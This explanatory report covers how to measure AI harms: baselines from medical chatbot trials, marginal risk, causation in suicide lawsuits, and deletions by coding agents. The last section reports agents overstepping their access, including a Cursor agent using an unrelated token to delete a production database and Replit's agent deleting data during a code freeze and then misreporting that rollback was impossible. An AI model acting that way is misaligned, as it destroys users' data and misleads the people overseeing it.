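| A qualified professional | Whether the AI could do an expert's job | Professionals' error rate on the same cases | Flatters the AI if the professionals are rushed or outside their specialty. Condemns it if its users could never have seen one |
| The help the user would really have had | Whether people are better off with the AI | A trial, or good evidence of what users did before | Flatters or condemns if the analyst assumes too little or too much other help |
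| Web search | Whether the AI improves on a free alternative | People doing the same task with a search engine | Flatters if the searchers get too little time. Hides the AI's effect if the search engine also gives AI answers |
| No help | Whether the AI is better than nothing | People doing the task unaided | Flatters almost any system |
| The previous model | Whether an update improved matters | The same measurements for both models | Flatters if the old model was unusually bad |
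| A fixed limit | Whether the rate meets a standard | The AI's own rate, and a reason for the limit | Flatters if the company picks the limit after seeing the rate. Condemns if no person could meet it |

The professional baseline is often the hardest to measure. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers need to measure human performance more rigorously and be more open about how they do it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MARIA* that the true outcomes of an existing process can be unknown, especially if everyone has long assumed that it is safe. An analyst who then compares the AI with a perfect doctor is in effect using a fixed limit of zero errors.

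Regulators sometimes set one baseline for everyone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a European transport principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". A new system under this principle may not add more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers have no shared baseline like this.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues compared chatbots with the help people normally use. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what care each patient needed, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants also listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others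 had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use anything they would use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group was about as good as these people at choosing the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

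Much of the models' knowledge was lost in their conversations with users. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the user left important details out of the first message, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Small differences in wording could also change GPT-4o's advice. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

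Developers can't easily avoid the cost of such a trial by simulating the patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, the simulated participants chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human figure, and their results for each scenario poorly predicted how real people did. Newer models than the ones tested would probably do better alone, but that wouldn't show whether their users would also do better.

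### Clinicians with an assistant

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI with trained users in 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit and interrupts with a red alert if it detects a possible serious mistake.

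The researchers randomly gave 52 officers the assistant and left 51 without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, possibly because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. Neither figure establishes that the assistant changed how often treatment failed.

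The officers' records did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics, found a similar pattern. There were 16% fewer diagnostic errors with AI Consult, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, but the difference in how patients felt afterward could easily be chance: 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

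### Why the trials point in different directions

The two randomised trials had similar results on the outcomes that matter most. Chatbots had no clear effect on the level of care people chose, and AI Consult had no clear effect on whether treatment failed. The results differed at earlier steps, where chatbots made the public worse at naming conditions while AI Consult improved clinicians' diagnoses and plans.

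Both trials used GPT-4o, so the choice of model doesn't explain much of the difference between their results. The British participants had to work out which symptoms to mention, then choose among an average of 2.2 suggested conditions, of which only about a third were correct. In Kenya, a trained officer had already examined the patient, and AI Consult read the notes without anyone having to ask it a question.

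The baselines differed as well. The chatbots mostly replaced search engines and a good public website, so people who switched lost something useful. AI Consult was added to visits that would have happened anyway. Penda already had regular audits and peer review, which left less room for improvement, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with fewer resources might benefit more. The officers also fully followed the AI's advice in only 195 of 1,000 red-alert cases that experts reviewed.

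### One question, three verdicts

The British participants all answered the question "What healthcare service do you need?" About 43% of their answers were right, with no significant difference between the groups, so people with a chatbot were wrong roughly 57% of the time. Here is the same error rate against three baselines, per 1,000 people:

| Baseline | Wrong without the chatbot | Wrong with the chatbot | Verdict |
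|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor | 100 | 570 | 470 more mistakes |
| Search and other usual sources | 570 | 570 | No difference |
| Guessing at random | 800 | 570 | 230 fewer mistakes |

The doctors' figure is invented, because Bean and colleagues didn't test doctors who hadn't helped to write the scenarios. The comparison also treats people without help as if they were guessing, although most would do better than that.

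A mixture of these baselines is more realistic. Suppose that on a weekday morning 30% of users would otherwise have seen a doctor, 50% would have searched and 20% would have guessed. Without the chatbot, 475 would be wrong (0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 570 + 0.2 × 800), so the chatbot adds 95 mistakes. At midnight, when no doctor is available, perhaps 70% would search and 30% would guess. Then 639 would be wrong without the chatbot, so it prevents 69 mistakes.

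A company could make its model look better by reporting the model's score instead of its users' score. GPT-4o alone was wrong 35.3% of the time, so the company could truthfully say that the model makes 38% fewer mistakes than the public, even though people who used GPT-4o made no fewer mistakes than people who didn't.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what people could already do or suffer without it. For misuse, evaluators usually compare the system with what a person could do using existing tools. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on whether models create risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. A chatbot adds very little risk by repeating a dangerous fact that anyone can find in a library, even if its answer looks alarming.

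*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies this idea to models that anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its method in six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the model would add.
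5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) quantifies the existing risk using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, then estimates how much language models add to it.

In an invented example, 1,000 people try to break into company networks each year, and 2% succeed. If an AI's help raises the success rate to 3%, that adds 10 break-ins. If the AI also leads another 500 people to try, and 3% of them succeed, that adds 15 more. An experiment that gives some volunteers AI and others only a search engine could detect the higher success rate but would miss the extra attempts, which account for most of the marginal risk.

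Marginal risk should also be stated as an absolute number. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### When the baseline moves

As AI spreads, "existing tools" come to include other AI models. In 2025, OpenAI judged the misuse risk of its downloadable model gpt-oss partly by comparing it with models already available, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Even a web-search baseline may now include AI. AI summaries in search results were uncommon when Bean and colleagues ran their trial, but a control group today would probably see many more.

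*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can look safe compared with the previous one while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If ten models in a row each add 5% to the existing risk, the total rises by 63%.

If companies judge their models against competitors' models, the least careful company could set the standard for the rest. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six companies' safety policies referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. They note that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

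The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes the objection more bluntly, arguing that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the total risk can't be small. A commenter replied with a calculation in which each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first to succeed has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of disaster is then (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%. With two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

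The calculation is correct, but it shows the problem with relying on marginal risk alone. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds 2.88 points, for a total of 8.64. The remaining 80 or so points aren't counted in any developer's marginal risk, because they would disappear only if more than one developer stopped.

A common response is to fix the baseline at a date. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological and chemical risks compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes fixed historical baselines in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Fixing the date stops small increases from becoming part of the baseline, but experiments get harder to run as the internet of 2021 gets harder to recreate. Companies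 can also reserve the right to change their requirements. OpenAI's *updating our preparedness framework* says the company may do so if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to verify that this has happened, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm and remain more protective than the competitor.

Others defend the moving baseline because strict safeguards on one more model may inconvenience its users without protecting anyone if the dangerous capability is already freely available. Williams and colleagues reply that this argument holds for misuse only if bad actors know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot that gives bad medical advice gains a million users, a million more people are at risk, however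 bad its competitors are, unless those people would have used a competitor anyway.

It is better to report both marginal and overall risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's newer policy commits it to publishing reports every three to six months that assess both. The marginal figure helps with a decision about one model, while the overall figure shows whether many such decisions have added up to something dangerous. Most evaluations don't yet provide even the marginal figure, because they still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

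### Harms without benefits

A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that on any other day she would have missed an abnormal heart sound in a baby she saw in Nairobi. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. No incident database would record this visit, and a trial that followed patients for 14 days could easily miss the benefit too.

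Counting only harms also rewards AI systems that refuse to help. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain ask a chatbot what to do. Of those who need a hospital, it persuades 50 to go who would have stayed at home, and wrongly reassures five who would have gone, so they stay at home. If its developer makes it refuse all such questions, the number of people harmed by its answers falls from five to zero, but 45 more people who need a hospital stay at home.

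The net benefit is the harm prevented minus the harm caused, both measured against the same baseline. Even a large trial can leave this figure very uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues' result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. At 1,000 visits a day, roughly what Penda's clinics handle, that range runs from about 4,700 fewer failures a year to 365 more. The researchers found no sign that AI Consult had caused serious harm, but detecting modest differences in rare outcomes such as death would take more than 100,000 patients.

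Weighing benefits against harms is no easier than weighing different harms against each other, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high. The five people whom the chatbot wrongly reassured also don't benefit from the help it gave the other 50, so an analyst should publish both numbers as well as the difference.

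## Deciding whether the AI caused a harm that a person carried out

A car that hits someone is clearly part of the cause of the injury, but a chatbot only produces text, and any injury depends on what somebody does after reading it. Comparing users with a good baseline can show whether they are worse off on average, but not whether the AI caused a particular death.

Asking whether an AI "caused" a death can mean three things. The first is whether that particular person would have died anyway, which is a matter of fact, though nobody can observe it directly. The second is how much the AI raised the chance of death, which researchers can estimate by studying many people. The third is who is responsible, which is partly a moral and legal judgement that data can inform but not settle.

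### One overdose, several causes

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. The man whose chatbot told him too high a dose of painkillers suffered liver damage. The wrong number is a but-for cause of that damage if he would have avoided it had he been given the right number. It isn't one if he was in so much pain that he would have taken the same amount anyway.

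One harm can have many but-for causes. If the man had also been drinking, and neither the alcohol nor the extra tablets would have damaged his liver on their own, both are contributory causes and both pass the but-for test. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. If two chatbots gave him the same wrong number and he would have trusted either, neither passes, even though the wrong number clearly led to the harm. California juries therefore decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it usually doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it.

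An intervening act is something a person does between the original mistake and the harm. Courts tend to ask whether the act was foreseeable, and a man following a chatbot's dosage advice is highly foreseeable. Courts have often treated suicide as an act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions where the defendant had a duty to protect the person or brought on their state of mind. This rule is about responsibility, so a court can apply it even when the harm would not have happened without the earlier event.

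A but-for cause can also be something that didn't happen. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. The chatbot had suggested a crisis line. Her therapist did not know she was suicidal, and her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. If her mother is right, the most important conversation was one Sophie never had with another person, and no transcript can show how it would have gone.

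### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

ChatGPT has so many users that tens of thousands of them will die by suicide each year even if it has no effect on anyone. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. Multiplying it by the number of users gives the expected deaths:

- 800 million users: 72,000 a year
- 900 million, the figure NPR used in August 2026: 81,000 a year
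- 1 billion, which OpenAI says it has passed: 90,000 a year, or about 250 a day

These are rough figures, because ChatGPT's users aren't a random sample of the world. The American rate is closer to 14 per 100,000, and rates vary a lot by age and sex. Breaking the users down by country, age and sex would give a better estimate, but the total would still be very large.

A death soon after someone used ChatGPT is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it. A death soon after someone discussed suicide with ChatGPT is stronger evidence, but the timing can still be a coincidence. By NPR's calculation, more than a million people a week tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intent, and many of them were in danger before they typed anything. Suppose people in crisis die at 50 times the usual rate, and nearly everyone who confides in a chatbot about suicide is in crisis. Those who confide would then die at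 nearly 50 times the usual rate even if the replies made no difference, a problem epidemiologists call confounding.

Some suicides among ChatGPT users would have happened without the chatbot, but it could still have caused others. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by just 1%, there would be 900 more deaths a year among a billion users. Nobody would notice them in the official statistics, because national suicide rates often move by more than 1% from year to year.

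Counting lawsuits can't replace a proper comparison, because some of the people suing OpenAI are alive and some bereaved families never sue. Rottenberg's parents, for example, chose not to. They learned about the chatbot only because her best friend searched her laptop months after her death.

### Turning a relative risk into a share of deaths

Relative risk (RR) is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among otherwise similar people without the exposure. The attributable fraction is the share of cases among exposed people that would not have happened without the exposure:

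attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

Suppose 18 of every 100,000 people who use a chatbot die in a year, compared with 9 of every 100,000 similar people who don't. The relative risk is 2. Nine of the 18 deaths are extra, so the attributable fraction is 9/18, or 50%.

| Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |

The doubled risk matters because civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. When the relative risk is above 2, more than half the cases among exposed people are in excess of the number expected without the exposure. Some American courts have required a relative risk above 2 when plaintiffs had no better evidence about their own injury. In 1995 a federal appeals court required families suing over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, to show that it more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Other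 courts treat a doubling as helpful but not essential.

Under a strict threshold, a chatbot could cause thousands of deaths a year without any family being able to win on the statistics alone. If a billion people used it and the relative risk were 1.1, there would be 99,000 deaths a year instead of 90,000. Each death would have only a 9% chance of being one of the 9,000 extra ones.

The average can also hide a group at much higher risk. If a chatbot tripled the risk for one user in ten and left the rest alone, the overall relative risk would be 1.2 (assuming everyone started at the same risk). The attributable fraction would be 17% overall but 67% in the affected group. And if a chatbot caused 1,000 deaths and prevented 1,000 others, the relative risk would be 1, the same as if it had no effect. So the attributable fraction is a reasonable starting point for an individual case when nothing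 else is known, but evidence about the person should change it.

### Studies that could separate cause from coincidence

A randomised trial is the most convincing way to rule out confounding. No one could ethically assign people in crisis to a chatbot that researchers expect to harm them, but a company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users and keep its existing protections for everyone else. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in suicides from a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, the trial would have to follow roughly four million people in each group for a year. About 350 people in the group without the new safeguard would be expected to die by suicide in that time. OpenAI could run a trial of this size, but a university couldn't. The result would show whether the safeguard works, but not whether people would be better off without the chatbot.

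Companies sometimes release a model or safeguard in some places before others, which lets researchers compare the two groups. Suppose monthly hospital visits for self-harm fall from 50 to 44 per million people in regions that get a safeguard, and from 50 to 48 in regions still waiting for it. The estimated effect is four fewer visits per million people a month, because visits would probably have fallen by two without the safeguard. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, so a new crisis line in only one group would bias the estimate.

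Researchers can also compare people with themselves. In a case-crossover study of 200 suicide attempts, they might compare each person's chatbot use in the week before the attempt with their use in a week two months earlier. If 60 people used a chatbot heavily only in the later week and 30 only in the earlier one, the estimated relative risk is 60 ÷ 30 = 2. This design controls for childhood, genes and long-standing illness, which are the same in both weeks, but not for a recent event such as a divorce, which could lead someone both to use a chatbot heavily and to attempt suicide.

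Drug-safety specialists use causality scales to judge single cases. The Naranjo scale, published by Canadian researchers in 1981, has ten questions. A case gains points if the reaction came after the drug, got worse at higher doses, eased when the patient stopped or returned when the patient started again. It loses a point if there is another likely cause and gains two if other causes are ruled out. A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and anything lower "doubtful". With the scale, reviewers consider the same evidence each time, but its points were not designed for conversations.

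| Design | Data from the AI company | Data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Who got which version | Deaths or hospital visits in both groups |
| Staggered release | Release dates, and user numbers by region and version | Monthly health records by region |
| Same person over time | Dated records of use | The exact date of the harm |
| Causality scale | Full transcripts, safety flags and model versions | Medical history, and accounts from family and friends |

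AI companies store the conversations but rarely learn what happened to the user, and coroners who record a death rarely read the conversations. Linking the conversations to death records would require consent or strict privacy rules and, most importantly, companies willing to take part.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that August. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it became his closest confidant within months. They say it drew him away from his family, gave him information about suicide methods and helped him plan his death. They also say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content but never stopped a conversation.

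Each allegation implies a different but-for question, such as whether Adam would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT, or if it had ended the conversations. Perhaps the most important allegation concerns a message in which he wrote that he wanted his family to find a warning sign and stop him. His parents say ChatGPT urged him to keep the sign hidden. If so, it may have removed a specific chance of rescue, which is easier to reason about than months of influence.

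OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The company says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people around him. OpenAI also blames his misuse of the product, which TechSpot notes includes breaking terms of service that forbid asking about suicide.

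His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to whether he would have died anyway, but they can't settle the question, because most people who have such thoughts don't die by suicide. Having those thoughts may even make the chatbot's replies matter more. The 100 referrals show that ChatGPT sometimes gave the right response, but they don't show that its other responses had no effect. The parents count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, and some of those may well be the same referrals, so neither total is very informative without the surrounding text.

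The misuse argument is about responsibility. It would be stronger if the use had been hard to foresee, but OpenAI's rule against asking about suicide is evidence that it expected people to ask.

The timing of the messages is ambiguous too. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The rise could have happened because ChatGPT made Adam worse, or because he turned to it more as he got worse for other reasons. A rough score on the Naranjo scale gives two points because his decline followed his use of ChatGPT, one because the two rose together and one because the death is beyond doubt. The final label depends on whether his earlier troubles count as another likely cause, which the two sides dispute. The total is 3, or "possible", if they do, and 6, or "probable", if every other cause is rejected.

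No court has resolved that dispute. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge joined the Raines' suit with 11 others, over Matthew Raine's opposition, and paused them all until a trial judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Swift reported that there could soon be 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

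The two sides also disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families may be able to win without proving that OpenAI was careless, but they would still have to prove that a defect caused the harm.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, got further on the question of responsibility, but not on causation. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, in October 2024. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026) recounts her allegation that he killed himself shortly after a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* encouraged him. The causal path she alleges is shorter than the one the Raines describe, leaving less time for other events to intervene. But the short gap can't show whether a boy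 who was already struggling would have died later without the chatbot.

Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment rules out liability for harmful speech, even speech that allegedly led to suicide. Its lawyer cited an Ozzy Osbourne song, the Daily Journal reported. If that argument had succeeded, the company would have won even if its chatbot had caused the death. The judge rejected it and let most of the claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The court also treated the app as a product at that stage, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). But judges assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so the court had not yet tested whether the chatbot caused any harm.

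JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case. Unless it reopens, no court will test the causation claim in this case. Companies settle both strong claims and weak ones that would be expensive or embarrassing to fight, so the settlement isn't proof of causation, and the lack of a verdict isn't evidence against it.

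### When the user means to hurt someone else

Investigators in Florida are looking into ChatGPT's role in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. They have expanded the investigation to include a 2026 killing at another university, whose accused perpetrator also used ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Faegre Drinker, the company says ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal.

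As before, an attacker's chatbot use may be a coincidence. More than half of American adults in one survey said they had used chatbots like ChatGPT, so about half of all attackers would probably have used one even if chatbots had never influenced an attack. Finding ChatGPT on a killer's phone is therefore not much stronger evidence of what caused the attack than finding a search engine there.

When the user wanted to kill someone else, the but-for question is whether they could have done it without the chatbot's help, rather than whether a person in distress would have survived. This is a question of marginal risk. The defence that the information was publicly available is weak if the chatbot turned scattered facts into a workable plan, or answered follow-up questions that the attacker couldn't have answered alone.

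It also matters whether the AI helped someone who had already decided to attack or gave him the idea. In the earlier example of network break-ins, AI raised the number of successes among 1,000 existing attackers from 20 to 30, so the attributable fraction in that group was 10/30, or 33%. Another 15 break-ins came from people who tried only because of the AI, so the fraction in that group was 100%. Transcripts can help show which group a real attacker belongs to, especially if they show whether he had a plan before he first asked the AI about the attack. According to The Guardian (2026), the 30 lawsuits over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which killed eight people, allege that ChatGPT induced the shooter to carry out the attack, a stronger claim than that it helped him.

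Even if an attack would not have happened without the AI, the attacker's choice counts for much more than the AI's contribution in deciding who is responsible. A deliberate crime is the classic intervening act, meaning a later act that can relieve an earlier party of liability, and the company's best argument is that it couldn't have foreseen the attack. Repeated warning signs in the conversations would weaken that argument. Blaming the user is also less effective against claims by the victims, who never agreed to any terms of service and did nothing wrong.

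Some cases don't fit under either misuse or self-harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, including that she was trying to kill him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes a complaint that explicitly claims neither death would have happened without ChatGPT. If the allegations are true, he meant to kill her, but he wasn't using the chatbot to carry out a plan he already had. An analyst who files the case under "misuse" would treat his intention as the starting point, when the family claims the chatbot helped create it.

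## Counting destructive actions by AI agents

An AI agent can delete a company's database by itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does no damage until somebody acts on it. Such a deletion is probably general-purpose AI's closest equivalent to a car crash. It happens at a definite moment, costs money, and leaves a record, and the owner soon notices because the website stops working. After an agent deleted one customer's database in April 2026, the hosting company published the exact request that did it in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

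Unlike a crash, a deletion can sometimes be undone. A database deleted on Friday may be restored by Sunday if someone kept a copy, so the count depends on when it is made and whether copies exist.

### Three databases that came back

In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent deleted his production database (the live one an application depends on) and then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. Replit's rollback feature restored the data, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026).

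In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on a website. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and dismantles cloud infrastructure from a written record of what exists. The record was out of date, and the agent dismantled the live site of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, along with its database and automatic backups. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Amazon, which hosted the site, had another copy of the database. According to Grigorev's own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he upgraded to a faster support plan at midnight and got the database back at about ten the next evening, with 1,943,200 rows in one table.

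PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when its login details didn't work. It found a token (a digital key) in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single request deleted both the database and the backups stored with it. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

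The hosting company, Railway, had separate disaster backups. Its chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). In all three cases, the data survived because someone had kept a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

### Deleted home directories

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and within days developers were complaining that it had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explained what usually went wrong in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The user had given Codex full access to the computer and turned off the sandbox, which normally stops an agent from changing files outside its project. The model tried to redefine $HOME, the name that stands for the user's home directory, to point to a temporary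 folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

Another company's agent had already made the same kind of mistake. In December 2025, Claude Code ran a command to delete three folders, but the command ended with a stray "~/", which stands for the home directory, so it also wiped most of a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis.

OpenAI mentioned "a handful of reports" of Codex deleting users' files and said that this happens extremely rarely, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. OpenAI promised extra safeguards, and Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports a fix in August. But OpenAI didn't say how many tasks people had given Codex with full access and no sandbox, so nobody outside the company can calculate the deletion rate.

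Even this small number of incidents depends on how each database groups reports. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines reports from several developers into one incident. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* covers only one of those reports, from the investor Matt Shumer, who lost most of the files in his home directory.

### Tests that provoke destructive actions

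OpenAI has a test for destructive actions, which it introduced in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Coding agents were especially likely to destroy data when they came across edits that the user had made while they were working. The test plants such edits in the agent's files and measures how often the agent leaves them alone. Successive Codex models improved from 66% to 76% to 88%, according to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. These are the results that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, which comes in three sizes:

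| Model | Overwrote the user's work | Finished the task correctly without overwriting anything |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 27% | 32% |

The second column of figures measures safely completed tasks, because an agent that did nothing would never overwrite anything. Sol destroyed work about 40% more often than GPT-5.5 but completed as many tasks safely. Part of the difference in destroyed work may come from the instructions, since OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra warnings to be careful and dropped them for GPT-5.6.

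Like OpenAI's hard prompts, this test doesn't give a rate for ordinary use, because every task contains a trap. It also covers only one kind of trap. An agent could respect every edit its user makes and still delete the home directory because it confused two folders.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added tests in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests and Astra in none. When OpenAI gave the models its usual policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rate was 0.0% for all four models tested, including the three GPT-5.6 models. These results offer little reassurance about coding agents running on people's laptops, where the home directories were lost.

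### Flags on ordinary coding work

OpenAI also has a measure based on ordinary work. It used the deployment simulation method to have both Sol and Astra redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees. An automated monitor then rated the severity of each attempt from 0 to 4. Severity 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

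| | Flags at severity 3 or above | Share of tasks | One flag per |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 0.135% | 743 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 0.063% | 1,595 tasks |

Astra had 53% fewer flags than Sol. With counts this small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69% (treating the two counts as independent), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's advantage over older models is less clear. Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI doesn't say how much more often, so Astra's improvement may partly reverse that increase.

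These flags also cover actions other than deletion. Severity 3 includes uploading private data and switching off monitoring systems, and none of the four Astra examples that OpenAI describes involves a deletion. In one, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Flags for searching for credentials were more common with Astra than with Sol, which matters because the PocketOS deletion began with an agent finding a token.

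Severity 4 is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, so it doesn't mean greater damage either. An agent that wiped out a hospital's records by mistake would stay at 3, the same severity as one that leaked a single password.

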